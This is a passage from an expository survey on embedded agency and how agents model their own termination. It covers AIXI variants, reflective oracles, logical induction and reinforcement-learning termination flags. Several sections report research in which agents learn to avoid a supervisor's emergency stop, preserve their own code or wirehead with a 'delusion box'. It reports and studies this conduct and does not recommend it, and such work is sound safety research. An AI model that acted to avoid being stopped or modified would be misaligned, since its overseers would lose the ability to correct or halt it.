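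Another commenter imagines AIXI running on several linked machines in different places. Whenever one machine breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act there. It could learn that each loss reduces its reward and infer that losing every machine would leave it with none. Bensinger grants that AIXI could find a computer whose output matches its own choices, but he expects it to experiment on that computer as it would on any other useful tool. AIXI would still protect the computer if it expected that losing it would end all future reward. But an AIXI running on a single machine would have to learn this without ever having destroyed its computer.

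Designers could teach AIXI about danger with a pain signal that lowers its reward as it approaches something harmful. People depend on pain too, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. One of Bensinger's objections is that AIXI would learn which things its trainers consider dangerous and miss dangers they had not foreseen. If a person has to press a button to punish it, AIXI may also learn that cliffs are safe when nobody is near the button.

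The punishment must also outweigh what the agent expects to gain from the dangerous act. Suppose AIXI controls a robot near a cliff, earns 1 point per step and has 10,000 steps left, so a fatal fall would lose it 10,000 points. Its trainers deduct 5 points whenever it approaches the edge. If AIXI assigns a 1% chance to finding 1,000 points at the bottom, and expects to keep earning as usual after the fall, jumping brings an expected gain of 10 points for a loss of 5. A penalty of 10,000 points would keep it away from this cliff. An automatic sensor could apply the penalty without a trainer, but someone must still decide what the sensor should detect.

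Wyeth's proposed remedy changes how AIXI treats its own past. Suppose engineers pass a harmless current through the computer that controls the delivery robot. The program has chosen to turn right, but the current makes the robot turn left. Ordinary AIXI records the action as "left" and continues from there. The world responds to "left" in the usual way, so AIXI's observations contain nothing unusual for it to explain.

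Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions. It uses only the percepts and recomputes, from the first step onwards, what AIXI would have chosen:

a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁).

The agent calculates that it would have turned right at the moment when its camera showed the robot turning left. Any hypothesis that fits the data now has to explain this mismatch. A simple explanation is a physical law by which current in one part of the computer changes what the robot does. The same law might imply that crushing that part would spoil every later action.

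Wyeth proves that his version of AIXI handles interference with its actions as well as ordinary AIXI handles any other feature of an environment. For any environment and any computable form of interference, his agent receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of the environment's rules. The proof requires AIXI to break ties between equally good actions consistently.

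Wyeth expects his agent to avoid the anvil if engineers give it plenty of data about the world and tamper harmlessly with its computer before it controls anything powerful, but the theorem does not show that it would. The agent would still have to generalise from small disturbances to a fatal one. Wyeth's argument also applies only to a machine that approximates AIXI very closely. He suspects, but has not been able to prove, that some approximations, given more computing power, would regard their earlier and worse decisions as interference and seek still more power to prevent it.

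### Agents whose code the environment can change

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. A device outside the environment still runs the code, and does so instantly. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a proposed version of its own code. The environment returns an observation o and the code c that will actually run next. Leaving out the weights for distant rewards, the value of an action is

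V(h, a) = Σ P(o, c | h, a) × [u(h′) + V(h′, c(h′))],

where h′ is the new history, u(h′) its utility and c(h′) the action that the returned code would take. AIXI's formula has a maximum over actions where this one has c(h′). If the environment replaces the agent with a program that does nothing, the formula gives the value of having a program that does nothing. The agent can therefore predict that damage will affect its later choices.

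Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", a device that can change its observations, including the reward, before they reach it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having the box, and r̄ its average reward if it has the box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.67 if r̄ is 0.5.

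An agent that can give itself the maximum reward at every step has nothing to gain from the outside world except more steps. Ring and Orseau analyze this case in an environment that can either leave the agent's code alone or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The reward is therefore 1 if the code is intact and 0 if it has been replaced. An agent whose only task is to preserve its code would use the same scoring rule, so with the same horizon, the two agents behave identically.

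Ring and Orseau call this an argument rather than a theorem. It applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment, though they think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way. It also depends on the delusion box. A delivery robot without one might risk its code for a valuable parcel, because its reward would depend on more than survival.

The other agents in the paper respond differently to the threat of modification. An agent that scores points for correct predictions can use the box to feed itself predictable input, but then it can't see dangers coming. One that seeks knowledge has no use for the box, since made-up observations teach it nothing about the world. It still needs to survive, but survival alone doesn't bring it knowledge. Even the agent built only to survive may permanently give up an action that deletes its code for a single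 step, and so never discover that the action has become safe.

An agent that can rewrite its own code can also change its goals. Suppose the delivery robot could change its scoring rule, or utility function, to award 100 points for every minute it stands still. If it judges its future by the rule it will have after the change, it will prefer standing still to making any delivery. It will avoid the change if it uses its current rule, because it would stop delivering. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Even a robot with the right scoring rule could make a harmful change if it failed to predict the effects.

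In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) also drop the assumption that the agent runs on a computer outside its environment. The environment runs the agent's code, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides. One of their examples is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting arrangement has to avoid or repel them.

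In this model, the programmers freely choose the first arrangement, and the environment's rules determine everything after that. Orseau and Ring rank possible agents by how well each would do and pick the best, whether or not it contains a self-model. This specifies what the designers want but not how an agent could represent itself. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version, in which the agent is only a set of bits in the environment, makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

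### Containing a description and predicting a choice

Minsky pointed out that a machine can hold a full description of itself. The following two-line program in the language Python does so without an endless series of copies inside copies:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked %r. (In the template, \n starts a new line and %% stands for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the program's own two lines. The program needs only one copy of the template because it uses that copy both as the pattern for the output and as the text to insert.

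Having its complete code does not allow an agent to predict every choice before making it. A *diagonal argument*, of the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can decide whether every program will halt, proves this:

1. Suppose a program P takes any agent's source code and correctly predicts whether the agent will turn left or right, always finishing before the agent moves.
2. Build an agent that contains its own source code and runs P on it.
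3. Make the agent turn right if P predicts left, and left if P predicts right.
4. P's prediction about this agent is wrong, so no such program can exist.

The argument rules out a self-prediction method that works for every agent, but a robot that always returns to its dock at 20% charge can still predict that it will do so. Even if an agent never contradicts its predictions, predicting a decision by running its whole decision procedure takes as long as deciding. To save time, it needs a shortcut, such as a record of what it did in similar cases.

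### Predicting a more capable successor

Shortcuts matter even more when an agent has to decide whether to upgrade its resources. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that an agent cannot use its limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, at least not in the time the environment allows.

Hibbard's self-modelling agent learns to predict how well it will do, without working out its future actions. After each action in its history, it adds up the utility it went on to receive. The value recorded for step i at the current time t is

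Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ u(hⱼ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹), summed from j = i to t,

where u(hⱼ) is the utility at step j, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. If the utilities after an action were 0.4 and then 0.8, and γ is 0.5, the value is (0.4 + 0.4)/0.75, or about 1.07. The division makes recent actions, which have only a few steps of results, comparable with older ones.

The agent adds these values to its observations and looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favouring shorter programs. It uses this program to predict the value of each next action and takes the one with the highest predicted value. If adding memory has raised its later values, or those of other agents it has observed, it can predict that more memory will help. Hibbard compares this to chess, where a program's rating rises with the number of moves it looks ahead. This relationship makes it possible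 to estimate how strong an improved program will be before building it, though not which moves it will play.

Such predictions are least reliable for upgrades unlike any in the record. Hibbard defines the agent mathematically and reports no experiments. A computer could run it in principle, but it would need so much computation that any real version would have to be an approximation.

An agent might instead demand a proof that its successor is safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on two problems with this approach. The "Löbian obstacle" arises when the successor acts only on what it can prove, using the same logic as the original. To approve the successor, the original must establish that whatever this logic proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true"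 only for sentences S that it can already prove. So the agent can't justify handing over even to a copy of itself. If it trusts its successors too easily, it may run into the "procrastination paradox". An agent with one important job postpones it because it expects its successor to get it done. Each successor reasons the same way, so the job never gets done.

### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

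An agent that hasn't finished a calculation is uncertain about an answer that already follows from what it knows. Schubert's agent, for example, could say that it did not yet know whether 76,543 is prime. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty. It requires every logical truth to have probability 1, so an ideal reasoner is certain of the answer from the start.

A limited agent can still estimate the chance that the number is prime. About 1 in 11 numbers of that size is prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 3. (It is in fact prime.) The agent could use this estimate to bet sensibly or to decide whether a full calculation was worthwhile. Researchers call uncertainty about a fact that calculation could settle *logical uncertainty*.

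In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed *logical induction*, a general theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm runs an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. The traders are betting strategies that a computer could carry out efficiently. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

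Suppose the market keeps charging 0.3 for sentences of the form "n is prime" when n is a large number ending in 5. A trader who noticed that these sentences are always false could sell shares in them forever at a profit, so the prices have to fall towards zero, even for numbers nobody has yet factored. If no efficient trader could find a pattern in which sentences are true, the prices settle at the overall frequency of true ones. If the distant digits of π have no such pattern, the algorithm will give each possible value of a digit a probability of about 0.1 until it has calculated that digit.

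The theory also covers sentences about the algorithm's own prices. One example is the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 0.5," with a new version for each day. If the price were clearly below 0.5, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were clearly above 0.5, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling. Over successive days, the price therefore approaches 0.5. This lets a logical inductor express uncertainty about itself, whereas an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted can always make a yes-or-no predictor wrong.

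Logical induction shows that an agent can, in principle, form accurate beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. Logical induction also doesn't specify how an agent should act on its beliefs.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a condition called a *grain of truth*. To meet this condition, an agent that predicts its own behaviour needs a hypothesis that describes the agent itself. Adding larger programs to AIXI's hypotheses doesn't help, because an agent that considers all of them is more complex than any of them.

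Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The answer is correct if the probability is above or below p, but may be random if it is exactly p.

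The contrary agent shows why the oracle must sometimes answer randomly. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of turning left is greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. A constant "yes" would be wrong because the agent would always turn right, and a constant "no" would be wrong because it would always turn left. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the agent turns left with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer randomly. Answers can provably be consistent in this way for all programs at once.

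A version of AIXI that consults a reflective oracle can include every program that consults the oracle among its hypotheses. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include the true one, a property called a "grain of truth". Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. An ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle by revising its answers indefinitely, but it can't determine when an answer is final. The theory still assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, so its implications are unclear for an agent that could improve itself by acquiring more of it.

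*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions from its past ones. It keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It values each action by predicting how it will behave afterwards and how the environment will respond, then takes the action with the highest value. AIXI instead searches every possible future and assumes it will choose the best action at each point.

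Suppose one corridor leads to a parcel worth 6 points. Another leads to a junction, where one branch is worth 10 points and the other nothing. If AIXI knows which branch is better, it values the second corridor at 10. If Self-AIXI predicts from its record that it will pick the right branch only half the time, it values that corridor at 5 and takes the first. If it later sees itself choosing correctly at 90% of similar junctions, it values the second corridor at 9 and switches to it. Self-AIXI can therefore represent futures in which it acts badly, while AIXI's formula excludes such futures.

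Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. First, the agent's own policy must be among its hypotheses, which reflective oracles can ensure. Second, the policy must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall from the best possible performance does not grow too much after actions it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that the second assumption holds but have not proved it. In experiments with practical approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

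Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about the rest of the world from its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler agent, *joint AIXI*, that drops this assumption. Joint AIXI uses one set of hypotheses to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it treats its actions as products of the same rules as everything else. It can evaluate an action it is unlikely to take because it gives every finite sequence a positive probability.

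Joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each percept copies the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI gives to the full series of correct copies falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI keeps this probability above a fixed positive amount because it takes its actions as given and only has to learn the copying rule. Joint AIXI weights its hypotheses partly by how well they predicted its actions, so an adversary who chooses those actions can distort the weights.

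The failure arises partly because joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. *Normalisation* divides each probability by the total. If joint AIXI gives a probability of 0.6 to a correct copy and 0.1 to an incorrect one, normalisation raises them to about 0.86 and 0.14. The normalised predictions become accurate in every computable environment without randomness, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open. They also don't know how serious the original failure is, because joint AIXI's own policy might never produce the sequences that cause it.

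*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent, its environment and any other agents in it. The oracles provide the grain of truth that joint AIXI lacks, so several such agents can make consistent predictions about others that are also predicting them.

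These agents can use their own choices as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that believes its copy will match its own choice with probability q expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If the agent treats its copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting always earns more.

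Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it, arguing that agents are often similar, for instance when several AI systems run the same underlying model. They also prove that an agent that favours simple universes will expect some connection between its policy and its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. Their universal agents are theoretical ideals that need a reflective oracle. The researchers compare them to AI agents built on language models, which can also predict their inputs and actions. However, these agents have no guarantee that any of their hypotheses about themselves is true.

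## How reinforcement learning represents an ending

An embedded agent's environment can pause it, switch it off or destroy it. Reinforcement learning software usually records such events with only one or two flags, which mark the end of an *episode*, a single run from a starting situation to a stop. The designers' choice of flag strongly affects what an agent learns about an ending.

### Seven events that can stop a run

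At least seven kinds of event could stop the delivery robot. They differ in whether any reward remains to be counted afterwards and whether the robot can learn from what happened.

| Event | Does value continue? | Can the agent learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success: the last parcel arrives | No, if the task ends there | Yes, on the next round |
| Failure: the robot tips over | Yes, if someone sets it upright | Yes, if it runs again |
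| Time limit: the run stops after a fixed number of steps | Only if the limit is not part of the task | Yes, but a wrong flag teaches it the wrong values |
| Interruption: a colleague holds the robot for a minute | Yes | Yes, within the same run |
| Reversible shutdown: the caretaker switches it off overnight | Yes, after a gap | Yes, if its memory survives |
| Replacement by a new version | Only if the old version's rewards include the new one's deliveries | The new version can, from the old one's logs |
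| Irreversible destruction | No | Not from its own case |

An agent can still learn about destruction from a model or from what happened to other machines. A simulated robot can also learn from thousands of fatal falls, because the program that trains it keeps running after each one.

### Terminal states, absorbing states and resets

Many agents learn values by *bootstrapping*, which means using their own estimate for the next state to improve the estimate for the current one. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards the target

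r + γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later rewards. If s′ is a *terminal state*, its value is zero by definition and the target is just r. Current software separates this case from a *truncation*, where the run stops but value continues. In *rl-triton* (2026), a library for such calculations, a terminated step gets a next value of zero and a truncated step gets an estimate of what would have followed.

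An *absorbing state* leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. Continuing to sum rewards after reaching it gives the same values as stopping, so one formula covers both finite and endless runs. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses the term for a physical condition in which no sequence of actions can bring a robot back to its starting situations. If a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step, it has a 37% chance of avoiding this for 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of avoiding it for 1,000. A *reset* puts the environment back at the start and keeps what the agent has learned, so a stuck robot loses only the rest of that episode.

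Whether a terminal value of zero attracts or deters an agent depends on the rewards it would otherwise get. The delivery robot usually earns 10 points per parcel and loses 1 per minute, so finishing a trip with 15 minutes still to drive is worth −5 points. If tipping over ends the episode without a penalty, it is worth 0, and a robot trained this way will learn to fall on long trips. A reward for every step instead encourages an agent to prolong the episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, and in one setting it learned to stand still and collect its bonus for staying upright.

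### Avoidance without a model of the ending

A simulated delivery robot is at the top of a staircase. If it drives forward, it falls and the episode ends with no reward. If it turns, it reaches a corridor where it can expect to earn 8 points. After enough episodes, its table of values holds 0 for driving forward and about 8 for turning, so the robot reliably avoids the stairs.

Nothing in that table represents the end of the run. The robot would have learned the same 0 for driving into a cupboard and sitting there forever without reward. The training program reads the flag that marks the fall, but the policy never receives it, and no observation follows the fall. If someone stretched a net across the stairs, the robot could not use the table to work out that the run would now continue.

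Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that the termination flag alone can make an agent avoid being stopped. They took a policy partly trained to land a simulated spacecraft and refined it while a simulated supervisor could press an emergency stop. In one test they set the penalty for a stop to zero but recorded each stop as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed, because every stop cut off the value of everything after it. They propose recording a stop as a truncation instead. With a penalty of 1 for a stop, this changes the target from −1 to −1 + γV(s′), so the only penalty is the one the designers chose. An agent may therefore avoid being stopped because of how its stops are recorded.

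### Discounting as a chance of not surviving

A discount factor can stand in for a risk of ending. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a run ends at the next step, given that it has lasted until now. With a constant hazard rate of 1%:

1. The run lasts long enough to collect the reward k steps ahead with probability 0.99ᵏ.
2. An agent that does not discount therefore expects r₀ + 0.99r₁ + 0.99²r₂ + … from a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on.
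3. An agent that is certain to run forever, but discounts with γ = 0.99, computes exactly the same sum.
4. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Without discounting, a reward of 1 per step simply counts the steps, so the expected run is 100 steps long.

Run lengths vary widely around this average, and half of all such runs end within 69 steps. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state that, for every policy, discounting by γ is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of termination, λ = −ln γ, in continuous time. We therefore can't tell from an agent's values whether it is impatient or expects to stop. The discount factor isn't a self-model, because designers usually pick it to make learning stable and the agent can't correct it. If they use γ = 0.99 in an environment where each step already has a 1% chance of ending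 the run, the agent counts the risk twice and values a reward of 1 per step at about 50.

Mortality explains only part of the discounting seen in humans and animals. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed.

The equivalence with a single discount factor also requires the hazard to be the same whatever the agent does. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) let it vary. Each action has a continuation probability α, which falls when the agent breaks a limit, such as by putting too much force on a joint. The reward becomes αr and the discount factor becomes γα. Adding a constant to every reward then adds an incentive to "survive", because the agent collects the constant only while it continues. Designers may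 add this incentive unintentionally when they turn an effort cost f into a reward of 1 − f.

That survival can be fictional, as in a version of the method the researchers call virtual termination, where rewards stop counting but the simulated body keeps moving. They used it to train a humanoid with 90 muscles, whose most realistic gait appeared after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an established method.

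### When the hazard rate is unknown

In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens if an agent knows that its hazard rate is constant but not how high it is. Suppose its beliefs about the rate λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Its chance of surviving until time t is then an average over all the possible rates:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the discount factor falls more slowly over long delays than in exponential discounting. With k = 0.01, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 1/11, or about 9%. With a known hazard rate of 0.01, it is 0.005%. The first figure is higher because the environment might be much safer than average, and long runs mostly happen in safe environments.

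The longer the agent survives, the lower the hazard rate it should also expect. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the update, which in this case lowers the expected rate from k to k/(1 + kt) after t steps. An agent that starts with an expected rate of 0.01 and survives 300 steps should then expect a rate of 0.0025.

This update prevents an inconsistency that people often associate with hyperbolic discounting. The agent with k = 0.01 values 10 points in 10 steps at 9.1 and 15 points in 100 steps at 7.5, so it prefers the 10. If both rewards are 300 steps further away, the values are 2.4 and 3, so it prefers the 15. Once the 300 steps have passed, an agent that starts again with its original curve will switch back to the 10. An agent that has updated its hazard rate to 0.0025 values the rewards at 9.8 and 12, so it still prefers the 15. *Decoupling Time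 and Risk* (2026) makes a related criticism of the method of Fedus and colleagues, arguing that hyperbolic discounting requires a time-dependent policy and that they overlooked this.

Fedus and colleagues' agent learns values for many ordinary discount factors and combines them in a weighted average to approximate discounting by 1/(1 + kt). They tested it on a choice between paths, where path i takes i² steps and pays i points, with a new hidden hazard rate drawn for each run. When the agent's assumed distribution of hazard rates matched the true one, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution, the advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for a single discount factor.

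The same method beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using ordinary exponential discounting did about as well. Learning over several time horizons seems to have produced the gain, so the Atari results give little support to hyperbolic discounting.

### Mistaking a deadline for a bad situation

Designers often cut training runs short to give the agent more varied starting points. Say a robot earns 1 point for every step it drives safely down an endless corridor. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the corridor is worth 100. The software stops each run after 100 steps and records a termination, so the last step has a target of 1, while every other step should have a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the robot can't observe the clock, it can't tell the last step from the others. Its estimate of the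 corridor's value settles at about 50, which wrongly implies that the corridor is dangerous.

Pardo and colleagues call this *state-aliasing*, because situations that differ only in the time remaining look identical. How dangerous a state appears also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent waits at the starting point for a whole run of T steps, one in T visits ends there, but none does if it always leaves at once. Stored experience therefore becomes misleading as the policy changes.

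The right correction depends on whether the deadline belongs to the task:

1. If it does, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, and value should stop at the deadline. This suits a delivery robot whose parcels earn nothing after the building closes at six.
2. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should add γV(s′) at the cut-off, as it would at any other step. This suits a robot that will keep working after training.

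The team compared the corrections in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move subtracted a point, and runs lasted three steps. An ordinary agent headed for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time. An agent that was given the remaining time stayed put when both goals were out of reach. An agent that counted the reward expected after the cut-off learned to head for the 50-point goal, however far away it was.

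When the agent controlling the one-legged robot had a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline to gain a little distance. That helps if the run ends at a fixed time, but it is a bad policy for a robot that has to keep going. Another agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps, with value estimates that included the rewards expected after the cut-off, and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

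The second correction is easy to get wrong because many simulators reset automatically and return the first state of the next episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on walking robots, points out that the software must instead use the state immediately before the reset. How the software records failures also matters. According to *ReBound* (2026), recording a collision as a termination makes a driving agent's value estimates include only the rewards up to its first crash. If the car could back away from the wall and carry on, those estimates leave out the rest of the drive.

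### Learning what makes an observer stop the run

People often stop a machine because small annoyances have added up. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who keeps a hidden running total C of costs and stops the agent at each step with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(b − C)),

where b sets the observer's patience. If b is 6 and each mistake costs 1, the chance of a stop is 0.2% per step with no mistakes, 5% after three and 50% after six. The agent never sees the costs, but it can estimate them from when the observer stops it and from all the times the observer does not.

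Their practical method trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid actions it has barely tried. It adds the estimated running total to the agent's observations and uses 1 − p as the discount factor. The team tested it in a driving game. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road. The new agent averaged 8.7 points, while the best agent without a cost model averaged 5.9.

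For a second version, five people marked 512 moments at which they would have stopped the car, and the researchers trained a stand-in for them on this data. The basic method scored 8.3 against 7.4, a small difference given the variation between runs. A variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward scored 11.8. Replacing the changing discount factor with a fixed one lowered the basic method's scores to 6.9 with coins and 5.9 with the human data, which suggests that modelling survival explicitly helped.

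This cost model comes close to a self-model of termination. It predicts the end of the agent's own run, guides its driving, improves with data and can estimate how much one more coin would raise the risk. However, it treats every stop as final and does not distinguish being paused from being scrapped. The agent also had no action that could affect the observer's ability to stop it, so the experiment does not test whether the agent would take such an action.

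Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, since a longer run collects more reward. However, an agent can avoid being stopped without doing its job. When the supervisor in the spacecraft simulation stopped only landings that were too fast, an agent trained solely to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues obtained successful landings by also keeping the agent close to its earlier policy. In tests with a supervisor who reacted 32 steps late, their method succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the method that only avoided stops.

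Later work focuses more on the person who intervenes. *MILE* (2025) assumes that people step in because of what they expect the robot to do, so its model includes their beliefs about the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026) lets the chance of an intervention depend on recent history and checks this model against real interventions. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) keeps the agent fixed and aims to help a person judge when to take over. The stop is an interruption because the person takes over for a set number of steps.

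### States from which failure is unavoidable

A *dead end* is a state from which a bad outcome is certain under every policy. An agent can reach one well before the run ends. For example, the delivery robot is in a dead end if it has 10% of its charge left, uses 1% a minute and is 15 minutes from its dock. It can still drive around, but its battery will run out whatever it does.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues detect dead ends, states from which a bad outcome is unavoidable, using a reward of −1 for reaching a bad terminal state and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable value of an action is then minus the smallest possible probability of a bad outcome. They prove that a state is a dead end exactly when this value is −1 for every action. Discounting would understate the danger,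 because with γ = 0.99 a certain failure 100 steps away would have a value of about −0.37. The values also limit how often the policy should choose a risky action. If an action leads to failure with a probability of at least 0.8, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

The team applied the method to the hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. One network estimated the risk of death under each of 25 combinations of treatment, and a second estimated the chance of recovery. In patients held out from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before a death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

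These flags do not prove that a patient was beyond help. To allow for errors, the researchers set the networks' red-flag threshold at an estimated value of −0.25 rather than close to −1. The records contain only treatments that doctors chose, often for the sickest patients, so a treatment may look harmful because sicker patients received it. The researchers did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice. They warn against using it to withhold care.

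An agent can learn to recognise dead ends only if its training data include them and label them correctly. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports learned policies that failed on larger versions of one planning puzzle, apparently because training had sampled too few dead ends. A version that computed values exactly solved every instance. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), the training method mislabelled dead ends. It turns failed runs into useful examples by treating whatever the agent achieved as its goal. In a puzzle about making snacks, some runs used up the gluten-free ingredients before every child who needed them had eaten. The method recorded these runs as successes because some children had been fed, so the agent had no examples that could teach it to save the ingredients.

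## The probability of death in universal agents

AIXI is an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Unlike reinforcement learning software, it has no flag to mark the end of a run, but the probabilities it gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying, and others as ignorance.

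### Programs that stop producing output

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts in sequence. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, either because they halt or because they get stuck in a loop. Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, uses an example to show how this affects predictions. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to sequences that begin with 010, 0.3 to those that begin with 0100 and 0.1 to those that begin with 0101. If the output always continued, the probabilities of the two longer beginnings would add up to 0.6. They add up to only 0.4, because the output may stop for good after 010. Once the predictor has seen 010, it therefore gives 1/2 to a 0 and 1/6 to a 1, and leaves 1/3 unassigned.

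A function of this kind is a *semimeasure*. The probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the sequence so far, but never to more. In an ordinary probability distribution, or *measure*, they always add up to exactly that probability. A universal predictor, which mixes all programs, loses some probability after every sequence because the mixture gives some weight to a program that outputs that sequence and then halts.

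Since no general method can identify all such programs, nobody can remove them from the mixture by testing them one by one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and a version of it shows that no other way of sorting the programs would work either:

1. Suppose a program could list all the computable predictors whose probabilities always add up to 1, and no others.
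2. A weighted mixture of the predictors on the list would be a computable predictor M that eventually learns every computable sequence.
3. Build a sequence by computing M's forecast at each step and writing down a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most one half.
4. A computer can produce this sequence, but M never learns it. So the list cannot exist.

A program can list all the predictors if the list is allowed to include those that stop. The mixture of this larger class also belongs to the class, so the contradiction disappears. A computer can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below but can never determine how close the approximation is. AIXI uses an interactive version of this mixture, so the probabilities it predicts can sum to less than one.

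### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula for the missing part, the *semimeasure loss*. After a history h and an action a, it is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is an environment, or an agent's model of one, and the sum runs over every possible percept e. If ν gives 0.7 to one percept, 0.2 to another and nothing to the rest, the loss is 0.1.

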